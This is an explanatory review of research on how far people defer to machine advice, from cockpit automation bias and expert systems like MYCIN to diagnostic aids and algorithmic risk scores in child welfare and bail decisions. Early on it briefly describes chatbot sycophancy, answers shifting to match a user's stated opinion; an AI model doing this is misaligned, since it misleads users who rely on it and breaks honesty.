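# How far people defer to instant machine answers on contested questions, compared with earlier expert systems

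## What deference to a machine answer is and how it is measured

Deference means adopting an answer because of who or what gave it, without judging the reasons for it. Suppose a town is about to vote on adding fluoride to its drinking water, and a resident asks a chatbot how she should vote. The chatbot is built on a large language model, which is software that learns from huge amounts of text to write about any subject. A few seconds later it gives her four fluent paragraphs in favour, and she votes yes.

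An onlooker could not tell why she accepted the chatbot's answer. She may have skimmed to the verdict and accepted it because the chatbot gave it, which is deference. Or she may have read the argument about children's teeth, thought it over and been convinced, in which case the same paragraphs in a leaflet would have persuaded her just as much. She may also have delegated the question, letting the chatbot settle it because she had grounds for thinking it gets such things right more often than she does, much as most people let a pharmacist settle a dose. Delegation is still a form of deference, because she judged the source rather than the reasons.

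Such grounds could include training and a record that others can inspect, both of which a pharmacist has. Records are harder to find on a contested question, meaning one on which informed people disagree because the evidence is disputed, their values differ, or both. Whether fluoride at tap-water levels affects children's development is a dispute about facts, which better studies could narrow. Whether a town may treat everyone's water for their own good is a dispute about values, and people who agree on every study could still disagree about it. How to vote involves both. So the woman might sensibly delegate the question of what the trials have found, while having no comparable basis for delegating the rest.

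The machines that people defer to have changed since the 1970s. An expert system, the typical advisory program of the 1970s to 1990s, applied rules taken from specialists to one narrow field, such as the choice of an antibiotic. An algorithmic score is a number or category that a program computes from data on a case and shows to the official or clinician who decides it. If that person merely approves what the machine has in substance already decided, the approval is called a sign-off. Chatbots made machine advice on any subject available to anyone with a phone. AI summaries, the machine-written answers that search engines place on their results pages, often reach people who didn't ask for them. Chatbots also tend to agree with the opinion or wishes of the person asking, which is called sycophancy. If a user mentions that she distrusts fluoride, she may get a different answer than she otherwise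 would, and if she defers to it, she is partly deferring to her own opinion.

### The cockpit experiments

The standard name for the problem, automation bias, comes from research in flight simulators. By the 1990s the aviation industry had automated much of the cockpit to reduce human error. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the automated aids were also creating a new kind of error, and they gave the pattern its name. *Automation Bias*, their 1998 study of airline pilots, traced it to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, so they may follow it when it is wrong or miss what it does not flag.

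People make a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt from an aid without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

The clearest measurements come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Each student completed eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressing a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watching four gauges for readings in the red. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the instruments. The aided students knew that the aid could be wrong or miss events and that the instruments were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted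 on six others.

On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the 1999 journal version, gives the same percentages. Other versions are less reliable. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six would make it 59%. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, cite the 65% as a drop in accuracy, but the unaided students received no prompts, so there is no unaided rate to compare it with.

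The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, its users got about eleven more right than the unaided students did. They lost about two of those eleven through extra omissions and four through commissions. Finding automation bias does not show that people would be better off without the aid.

Professional pilots made the same mistakes. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. Although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other fire indicators were available, virtually all of them shut down an engine. Afterwards the same pilots said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls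 that some pilots explained their actions by "remembering" several confirming indicators that had never been present, which she calls phantom memory. This is a problem for measuring deference by asking people why they accepted an answer.

Simple reminders to check did not help much. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on every prompt reduced errors of either kind. Telling participants that they must verify every prompt made no reliable difference either. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commissions to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not change omissions. Mosier reports that the pilots with a stronger internal sense of accountability for how they used the automation checked more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and pilots who are careful in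 general may both feel more accountable and check more often.

The students' rates do not carry over to the fluoride voter. The students had a demanding manual task competing for their attention, a condition that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, links to complacency about automation. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home usually has attention to spare. But the students could check a prompt by glancing at a gauge they knew to be infallible, while the voter can only check the answer against more text, some of which disagrees. The distinction between the two errors does carry over, I think fairly directly. An answer can mislead her by what it asserts, and it can also leave out the objection about consent, which she then never considers.

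Researchers have since used the term more loosely. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This definition does not cover omissions, and it presupposes a judgment about how much reliance is too much. Over-reliance is clearer as a separate term for accepting machine advice that is wrong, or accepting more of it than its accuracy warrants.

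### Following rates

The simplest measure is the following rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the advice. When the advice is usually right, a high following rate doesn't show whether people also follow it when it is wrong. Skitka's aid issued 94 prompts, of which 88 were correct. The students complied with 94% of the correct prompts and 65% of the wrong ones, but because only six prompts were wrong, they complied with about 87 of the 94 overall, or 92%. That overall rate could be mistaken for well-judged trust in an aid that was right 94% of the time. Careful studies therefore report the rates for correct and wrong advice separately.

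Even the 94% rate of agreement with correct prompts overstates the aid's influence. Unaided students responded correctly to 82% of the same 88 events, so most of that agreement would have occurred anyway.

Researchers can find this out by using a control group, or by having people answer before they see the advice and recording whether they change their answers. Amiot and colleagues took the second approach with 48 people and 20 questions on wilderness survival, which an assistant asked over a messaging platform. Some participants believed the assistant was a chatbot and others believed it was a human researcher, though an experimenter played both roles. On up to half the questions, the assistant contradicted the participant's answer, whether or not it was correct, and offered a chance to change it. People switched 64% of the time for the supposed chatbot and 31% for the human. The "chatbot"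 also replied in about 2 seconds and the "human" in about 12, so some of the gap may come from speed. Because the assistant contradicted right and wrong answers alike, the switching rate measures its influence, not whether participants ended up better informed.

Asking people for a first answer also has a drawback. It makes them do some thinking they might have skipped, and it may give them a position to defend. Most people who type a question into a chatbot have not settled on an answer beforehand. Studies that ask for a first answer can show who changed their mind, but they may therefore understate deference among people who never had a view to change.

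### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman first guesses that fluoridation would cut tooth decay by 10%. The chatbot's figure is 30%, and she settles on 25%. Her weight of advice is (25 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her first guess, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the chatbot's figure.

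*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who averages her own estimate with the advice, weighting each by how precise she believes it to be. Let r be the variance she attributes to her own estimate divided by the variance she attributes to the advice. Her final estimate is then (first estimate + r × advice) / (1 + r), so the weight of advice is r / (1 + r). A weight of 0.5 means that she treats the chatbot as equally precise as herself. At 0.75, r is 3, and she treats it as three times as precise. If the two are equally precise and err independently, 0.75 is over-reliance even when the advice happens to be good. The weight of advice can also show algorithm aversion, which is giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good or worse advice from a human.

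Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people make forecasts about municipal tasks, see numerical advice, and forecast again. When advice from two AI sources was on the screen, participants gave their first judgment roughly a third of the weight in their second forecast. When getting advice from a personal AI took an extra step, some never sought it and others tried but failed to get it. Weight of advice describes only people who received the advice, so it can be high even in a population that rarely asks for it. Pooled estimates, which combine many such experiments, have the same limit.

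The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero, and unstable when the two are close. An average weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the people ignored it and half adopted it completely. A weight of 1 does not distinguish someone who deferred from someone who read the reasoning and agreed with it.

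### Following less, and telling right from wrong

A person can follow or reject advice that is right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI model that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written explanation for each verdict. The table gives each outcome as a share of all decisions, first for the group that saw only the overall verdict and then for the other group.

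| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | 50.8% → 58.0% | 14.1% → 16.1% |
| Person overrides it | 24.2% → 17.0% | 10.9% → 8.9% |

Correct decisions, shown in the top left and bottom right cells, rose from about 62% to 67%, mostly because people followed the model's advice more often. They followed right advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% in the other group, and wrong advice 64.6% of the time, compared with 56.2%. Since the model was right three times in four, following it more often produced more correct answers even if people judged its advice no better. The difference on wrong advice was small enough to be chance, so the cautious conclusion is that Mishra and colleagues found no sign of people getting better at spotting errors.

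Reading each cell of the table from right to left shows the effect of replacing the fuller display with the plain one, as a designer might do to curb over-reliance. Acceptance of wrong advice falls by two points, which the designer might call a success, but rejection of right advice rises by seven. An intervention that makes people follow advice less has taught them something only if they keep following right advice. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict, better than either group did. The experiment did not record participants' answers before they saw the advice, so some of the apparent following was coincidental agreement.

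### When there is no answer key

The whole table depends on the judgment of three automotive experts, who decided which of those car prices were reasonable. Nobody can label advice on the fluoride vote right or wrong in the same way. A researcher could treat the majority view of experts as the right answer, but on a factual dispute that assumes what is in dispute, and on a question of values it is unclear whose expertise would count. Researchers can therefore measure over-reliance, in the sense of accepting wrong advice, on the checkable parts of an answer but not on the contested question itself. If the chatbot misreports what a trial found and the woman believes it, she has made an ordinary commission error.

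Following rates and weight of advice can still be used on contested questions, because neither is calculated from a correct answer. Most studies of these questions use a related measure, attitude shift. For example, people rate their support for fluoridation from 0 to 100 before and after reading the answer, while a comparison group reads something unrelated. This measure is more informative when half the participants are randomly assigned to read a case for and half a case against. If both halves move towards the case they read, the state of the evidence cannot explain the whole movement, since it was the same for everyone. The source or the fluency of the prose might explain it. The reasons given might also explain it, because both sides of a real dispute usually have some.

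To isolate deference, researchers have to vary the reasons given for an answer while keeping the source and conclusion the same. For example, one group might read a careful argument for fluoridation and another a weak one, both from the same chatbot. If both groups' opinions shift equally, that suggests the reasons had little effect. At least one experiment on moral and political questions has tried to separate the influence of the reasons from that of the source. Insensitivity to the quality of reasons is probably the closest thing to a direct measure of deference on a contested question. However, it requires agreement on which arguments are weak, and it can't distinguish readers who try to weigh the reasons but do it badly from those who never weigh them.

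Another measure is how often people suspend judgment, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", when they have that option. If 40% do so unaided but only 15% do so after reading a confident answer, the answer has led many unsure people to form an opinion. This may be good or bad, depending on why they were unsure. Someone who had never thought about fluoride and has now read a decent summary may have good grounds for her opinion. Many experiments force participants to choose a side, so they cannot detect this effect.

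Researchers can also log behaviour, mainly which sources people open after reading an answer. Logs avoid the problem of the pilots who remembered indicators that were not there. But they are poor evidence of whether people read the sources they open, or defer to the answer when they open none. A dentist who knows the trials may open nothing because she has already checked the answer against what she knows, and her log will look the same as that of a voter who read only the first line.

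## How far professionals followed expert systems

MYCIN, the most discussed of the early expert systems, advised doctors on antibiotics. A group at Stanford University was running test cases on it by 1973, first for bacteria in the bloodstream and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors treating meningitis often have to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the microbe. Few doctors see enough cases to become good at this, so a program that held specialists' knowledge looked useful.

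### A consultation with MYCIN

The doctor typed answers to the program's questions about the patient's history, examination and test results, and could reply that something was unknown. The program worked out which organisms the treatment had to cover, allowing for complications such as a head injury or a weakened immune system, and picked drugs that would cover them without triggering an allergy. If the doctor asked why, it gave a justification. A printed typescript recorded the questions and the advice.

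Expert systems applied if-then rules, which are easier to follow in law than in medicine. A team at Imperial College London turned the British Nationality Act into such rules, and *The rise and fall of the legal expert system* (Leith, 2010) reproduces one. Roughly, a person is a British citizen if she was born in the UK after the Act took effect and had a parent who was a British citizen when she was born. Given those facts, the program reaches the conclusion mechanically. A user who doubts the conclusion can check the conditions to find which one she disputes.

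Getting MYCIN's rules right took years. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, trace the system's knowledge of meningitis to the experience of infectious disease specialists, published case series and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals. The developers had run perhaps a hundred cases by 1973, revising the rules whenever a case exposed a problem, and they published their most careful test six years later. The work covered two kinds of infection. Leith recalls that British research funders in the 1980s expected much faster results, and that some thought a group of experts could set out the rules of their field in a few days and leave the rest to a programmer.

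Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's advice on ten difficult meningitis cases. They gave case summaries to the program, five Stanford specialists and three less senior people, and added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists. The best of the five scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. Because the study had only ten cases, it is safest to conclude that MYCIN was about as good as a specialist.

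In two earlier tests, the raters knew they were judging a program. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, mentions evidence from the first test that the raters judged it differently, and perhaps more strictly, than they would have judged a human consultant. That would be a form of algorithm aversion, so the developers hid the program's identity in the meningitis test.

The leading specialists who rated MYCIN's prescriptions also disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight raters. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The question was narrow but contested, and later microbiology results could settle only part of it, because specialists also disagreed about how many drugs to give as a precaution.

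The test measured the quality of MYCIN's advice. It could not measure deference, because nobody in it was deciding whether to follow that advice for a patient on the ward. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising doctors would accept the program.

### Wrong advice on legal cases

Two Dutch experiments provide some of the most direct evidence on why people follow expert systems. The first, reported in *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998), compared how 84 people judged advice from an expert system and from human advisers when both used the same argument. They thought the expert system was more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and written as if-then rules.

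The argument was the same, so the label must have made the difference. The preference is a little odd, because an expert system's rules are the opinions of human specialists. Writing them as rules may make them more consistent, but it does not remove any bias the specialists had. On a question that divides specialists, a system built with one camp will reproduce that camp's view, and users may mistake it for a neutral one. However, the experiment recorded what people thought of the adviser, which is weaker evidence than what they did.

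In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) studied how people responded when the system was wrong. Amiot and colleagues cite a rate of 79% agreement with wrong advice on law cases, even though participants had a correct analysis from an attorney at the same time. That figure is probably a share of individual judgments rather than of participants, because Dijkstra reports that only 36 of the 71 participants agreed with the wrong advice every time. If so, and if everyone judged the same number of cases, the 35 who disagreed at least once still agreed about 57% of the time.

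Dijkstra explained the agreement with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion which holds that people sometimes work through an argument and sometimes rely on a cue, such as who is making it. The participants who always agreed reported less mental effort, scored lower on questions about what they had read and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system, which is deference in the strict sense.

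However, this comparison groups people by how they behaved, so it can't establish why they behaved that way. Someone bored by the exercise would also agree with everything, make little effort and remember little, whoever the adviser was. The 1998 result gives some reason to think the computer mattered, because the label and the rule format together made a problem seem easier, and people tend to study easy problems less. But nobody's liberty or money depended on these cases, and a lawyer advising a real client would have more reason to read the attorney's analysis.

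Checking a legal answer means comparing arguments, so it is closer to checking an answer on a contested question than reading a cockpit gauge is. Researchers could also use Dijkstra's measures of effort and recall on contested questions, because neither measure requires an agreed answer.

### Doctors who changed their diagnoses

Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, reviewed 74 studies of people working with decision aids in medicine, aviation and other fields. Two of the medical trials recorded doctors' diagnoses before and after they consulted a diagnostic program, so the results can show how often doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis or corrected a wrong one. The programs, Iliad and Quick Medical Reference (QMR), suggested possible diagnoses for a case and covered a much wider range of illnesses than MYCIN.

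Friedman's 1999 trial used both programs with 216 people, from final-year medical students to faculty. Berner's 2003 trial used QMR with 70 residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The percentages in the two middle rows below are based on the counts in Goddard's review and, for Friedman's trial, on nine cases per person.

| | Friedman, 1999 | Berner, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before consulting the program | 39.5% of cases | 55% of cases |
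| Right diagnosis abandoned afterwards | 117 cases (15% of those right at first) | 21 cases (14% of those right at first) |
| Wrong diagnosis corrected afterwards | 232 cases (20% of those wrong at first) | 20 cases (17% of those wrong at first) |
| Right after consulting the program | 45.4% of cases | 55% of cases |

Goddard reports the right diagnoses that participants abandoned as a share of all cases, which comes to 6% in Friedman's trial and 8% in Berner's. These shares understate the problem because they include cases where participants started out wrong. When participants started out right, they abandoned the right diagnosis about one time in seven. Goddard's highest figure, 11%, comes from a study of electronic reference sources that doctors chose for themselves, not expert systems.

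Participants in the two trials spoiled right answers and corrected wrong ones at similar rates, yet Friedman's improved overall and Berner's did not. Most of the difference comes from their starting accuracy. Friedman's participants were initially wrong on 60% of their cases, so they had more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose. If they had started at 55% right and kept the same two rates, they would have corrected about 9% of cases and spoiled about 8%, for almost no net gain. A program like this helps people who are usually wrong but does little for people who are right more than half the time, unless they can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

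Some of the lost diagnoses may have had little to do with deference. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* reports that participants in Friedman's trial could list up to six diagnoses, and that a case counted as right if the true one was among them. A participant with a full list had to delete a diagnosis, possibly the correct one, to add one of the program's suggestions. The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the program's effect from that of thinking about the case a second time.

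In Berner's trial, where QMR put a diagnosis on the screen strongly affected whether residents adopted it. QMR displayed the right diagnosis prominently on only 17% of screens. In eight cases, a resident had missed the diagnosis and QMR displayed it prominently, and the resident added it in seven of them. When it was further down, residents mostly kept their own wrong answer. Goddard takes the trial as evidence that people are also more likely to accept wrong advice when it is prominent.

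The program's design also mattered. In 1993 Guerlain tested two versions of a program with 32 certified blood bankers, the technicians who identify antibodies in patients' blood. One version could rule out antibodies automatically. The other, a critic, left the technicians to rule them out one at a time and displayed a short error message when it disagreed. On cases that the program's knowledge covered, technicians misdiagnosed 5.6% with the automatic version and 11.9% with the critic, a difference that could be due to chance. On cases beyond its knowledge, they misdiagnosed 76% with the automatic version and 43% with the critic, and practitioners at every level did worse with the automatic version. Both groups used a program, so the experiment does not show how many of these errors they would have made without one. But it suggests that professionals are less likely to follow a faulty program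 when they have to do the work first.

Goddard also pooled four trials that compared people given wrong computer advice with people given none. The wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Three of the trials concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms, and the fourth concerned nurses checking drug orders. So this is better evidence about advice supplied with the task than about a program that a doctor chooses to consult.

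Hillson's 1995 trial, one of the four, shows that much of what looks like deference to a computer can be coincidence. Forty family doctors and general internists diagnosed written cases with electrocardiograms, and about half of them also saw a computer's reading. In three cases the reading was misleading. Doctors who saw it made the error it suggested 87% of the time, compared with 70% for doctors who did not see it.

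Dermatologists followed a program's advice much less than the participants in the law experiment did. In a 2005 experiment by Dreiseitl, 52 dermatologists judged skin lesions before seeing the program's recommendation, and were willing to reverse a yes-or-no decision because of it in 24% of cases. Less experienced doctors reversed more often, and doctors were more willing to accept the advice when they felt unsure. The experiment did not measure whether the changes were improvements, so it can't show whether the doctors followed the advice too often or too rarely. Nor does it show that dermatologists are more resistant to advice than the participants in the law experiment, because the fields, the advice and the procedures were all different.

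### Systems that went unused

Many expert systems could not mislead professionals because they were never used at work. Leith writes that MYCIN went unused when it moved to the hospital wards, and that PROSPECTOR, a celebrated program for mineral exploration, was never used in practice. He has criticized legal expert systems since the 1980s and has old grievances, so his account needs some corroboration. A member of the PROSPECTOR team supports part of it, having protested in print that a reviewer's talk of a "hundred million dollar success story" had no factual basis. The protest is more credible because developers don't usually play down their own successes.

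*The Problem of Evaluation*, by MYCIN's developers, gives a similar picture of the field. It sets out nine steps from designing an expert system to releasing it. Many systems got no further than the third, informal trials on test cases by the developers. Only a few reached a structured test of their decisions, and essentially none had been formally tested for acceptability to their intended users. Users may also reject a program that takes too much of their time, according to the chapter, even if it excels at everything else. Typing was another obstacle, since many doctors had never learned and saw no reason to.

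The complaint about time lasted for decades. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, a study of a later web-based aid, reports that computerised diagnostic aids were widely available but had shown no significant improvement in real-world decisions, and attributes this mainly to the long consultations they required. In *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou (2017) found that such systems were still little used, which they attributed to poor usability and to programs being separate from the doctor's ordinary work and from the electronic patient record.

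Ignoring these programs may often have been sensible. Among the 144 qualified doctors in Friedman's trial, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. At that rate, a doctor would have to run about 23 difficult cases through the program to list the right diagnosis in one more of them. The program would help less with routine cases, because she would get more of them right without it. The students had more to gain. If the three groups were the same size, the overall figures imply that their accuracy rose by about nine points, from a much lower start.

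For the same reason, non-use is poor evidence of algorithm aversion. A doctor who skips a program because it takes too long hasn't seen its advice, so she hasn't judged it worse than a colleague's. If she had seen it, she might have trusted it completely.

Lawyers and funders hoped that legal expert systems would give the public cheap advice without the need for expensive experts, but Leith thinks that fear of liability helped to end their sale to the public. His deeper objection is that the designers mistook law for a set of rules. Judges have to interpret legislation in a social context, even when a rule looks complete, as the citizenship rule above does, and the cases that people take to court are often those in which the interpretation is disputed. He thinks a program could apply settled law, where its advice was worth little more than a checklist, but would struggle where clients most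 needed a lawyer. His argument gives a reason to think that rules taken from experts would be least useful on contested questions, where the experts would have supplied different rules, though it does not show that a useful legal program is impossible.

### Shown the advice or free to ignore it

The experiments measured how often people followed advice they were given, while the record of non-use shows how rarely they sought it. Dijkstra's participants were given the system's advice. A doctor on a ward had to decide that a case was worth the time, go to a terminal and type in the details before getting any advice. The share of all decisions in which someone follows a program is the share in which they consult it multiplied by the share of those consultations in which they follow its advice. If lawyers agreed with an expert system 79% of the time but consulted it on one case in twenty, they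 would be following it on about 4% of their cases.

People may be more inclined to follow a system's advice when they choose to consult it. The junior doctors in the paediatric study consulted the program when they felt they needed help, and Dreiseitl's dermatologists deferred to the system more readily when they were unsure. An experiment that shows everyone the advice on every case would overstate the system's influence on a profession, because professionals seldom consult such systems voluntarily, but it could still understate the influence on those who do.

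Working doctors do follow a program's advice when they receive it without asking for it. Hospitals commonly have a computer read an electrocardiogram first and a doctor correct the reading afterwards. Bogun's 2004 study reviewed the records of patients whose tracings the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that the label was wrong for 382 of them. The doctor who ordered the test had failed to correct it for 92 of these patients, or 24%, and 39 patients received inappropriate treatment as a result. Some of these doctors might have misread the tracing without the computer, as Hillson's did. Doctors followed a program more usefully in Durieux's hospital trial, which tested computer advice on preventing blood clots. They changed 69 of their initial prescriptions to match the program's recommendation, but left 44 inappropriate prescriptions as they were.

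Professionals do not always defer to advice they cannot avoid. In *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013) recruited 178 specialists in detecting deception, most of them from the American Polygraph Association and the rest from Frontex, the European Union's border agency. Each used an expert system while judging whether someone was lying, and the system immediately contradicted their judgment. Elkins and colleagues suspected that experts ignore such advice because it threatens their view of themselves as experts. Before the task, they had some participants affirm their worth in an unrelated area, which earlier studies had found made people less defensive. This affirmation made the specialists more objective about the system but no more accurate.

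Reducing the threat to these specialists' pride made them more objective, which supports the idea that threat was part of their reaction. But their judgments did not improve, which suggests that they had other reasons for keeping their own answers, or that being fairer to the system did not help them see when it was right. Like the dermatologists, they had committed to an answer before the program disagreed, and their professional reputations depended on being able to give one. Someone asking about a contested question outside her own field usually has no answer to defend and no reputation at stake, so these specialists' resistance is a poor guide to how she would respond.

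## How officials and clinicians respond to algorithmic scores

Most expert systems influenced few decisions because professionals had to choose to consult them. An algorithmic score usually arrives with the case, whether or not the official wants it. Some of these scores date from the time of early expert systems. Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* (2025). At that time, the developers of the expert system MYCIN were still testing it.

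When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The county gives these workers a score for the case, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Two statistical models, built from referrals made between 2010 and 2014, estimate how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and to be the subject of another call. A program converts each estimate to a number from 1 to 20 and displays the highest number for any child in the case. During the study period, workers saw a score on 92.5% of referrals, without reasons or a list of the facts behind it.

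Unlike a doctor using MYCIN, a call worker who doubts a score of 17 has no rule to dispute. She can only compare the number with what the caller said and what the county's records show.

The argument for using scores is that they tend to predict better than people do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a pooled analysis of 136 studies in which formulas predicted health and behaviour about 10% more accurately than human forecasters. But a score addresses only the factual question of how likely a defendant is to miss his court date, and the judge must also decide the contested question of whether that likelihood justifies keeping him in jail. Two judges who accept the same score can decide this differently. So an official who departs from a score has not necessarily made a mistake, or even distrusted the score. A call worker might believe that a family is high-risk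 and still see no point in a second investigation a week after the first.

### Aversion and appreciation in the laboratory

In the first of five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played a business-school admissions officer. They used application data to forecast how real students had ranked in their class, and a statistical model built on the same kind of data made its own forecasts. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's results on 15 applicants, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Each then chose whether a cash bonus for forecasting ten more applicants would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

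The model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably reduce people's confidence in themselves.

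Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right, so seeing almost any of its results would have disappointed them. In the largest experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform still chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

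Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, appear to have found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them guess again. Half heard that the estimate came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. The weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the other people. For forecasts of songs' chart positions it was 0.37 and 0.21, and for guesses about how a stranger would rate a potential date it was 0.38 and 0.26. The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the dating result expected, on average, that people would give the algorithm less weight.

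Participants gave the algorithm more weight, but they did not over-rely on it. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, so they would have done best by adopting its answer completely. On average, they gave its answer a weight of 0.34.

The two sets of experiments mostly measured different things. Participants in Logg and colleagues' studies never saw the algorithm's record. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model's record also tended to prefer it or were indifferent, and the aversion appeared after people saw it make errors.

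People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. They found that 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model err also put people off using it when the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

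Expertise reduces the weight people give to advice of any kind. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national-security professionals on four tasks, including forecasts about Brexit and cyber attacks. The public gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

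Experience, having her own opinion of a case, and having seen the score fail before can all lead an official to give it too little weight. However, she may see only some of its failures. A judge can see that the score was wrong if she releases a low-scoring defendant who then commits a crime, but not if she jails a high-scoring defendant who would have come back to court.

The fluoride voter may never see the chatbot proved wrong, so she is better compared with the participants who had seen no results than with those who had. This suggests she would be fairly receptive to the chatbot's answer. But those participants received only a number and could judge it only by its source, while she can also read the chatbot's argument.

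*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2016 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers even slightly. Officials can usually go further and override the score.

### A faulty score on the child-welfare hotline

For some time after Allegheny County introduced its tool in 2016, a technical fault entered zeros for some of the models' inputs. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but others were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

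If a child's estimated risk of placement was 18 or more, the program labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers sent investigators on 66% of the referrals with this label, and on 57% of those labelled in error. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The workers seem to have chosen well, since investigators offered services to more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others they visited in that range.

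De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can correct for a bad score, but the workers might have made many of the same decisions without seeing a score, because they had the call and the county's own accurate records. Before the launch, they already investigated 58% of the referrals that would have received the mandatory label. They apparently never noticed the fault, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have if the program had displayed the facts it was using.

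The workers did use the tool. After the launch they investigated 71% of the referrals that truly belonged in the mandatory group, up from 58%, while the share investigated overall stayed at about 45%. They had learned to read the records before any score existed. Workers hired afterwards might not have the same skill, and the study can't show how they would have done.

### Judges who depart from the score

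Judges have departed from risk scores often enough to frustrate reformers who hoped the scores would greatly reduce jail populations. In Kentucky, the share of defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, but it would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the state's tool, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

The judges also followed the tool unevenly. In a 2019 study of Kentucky summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk when the defendant was white and as higher risk when he was Black.

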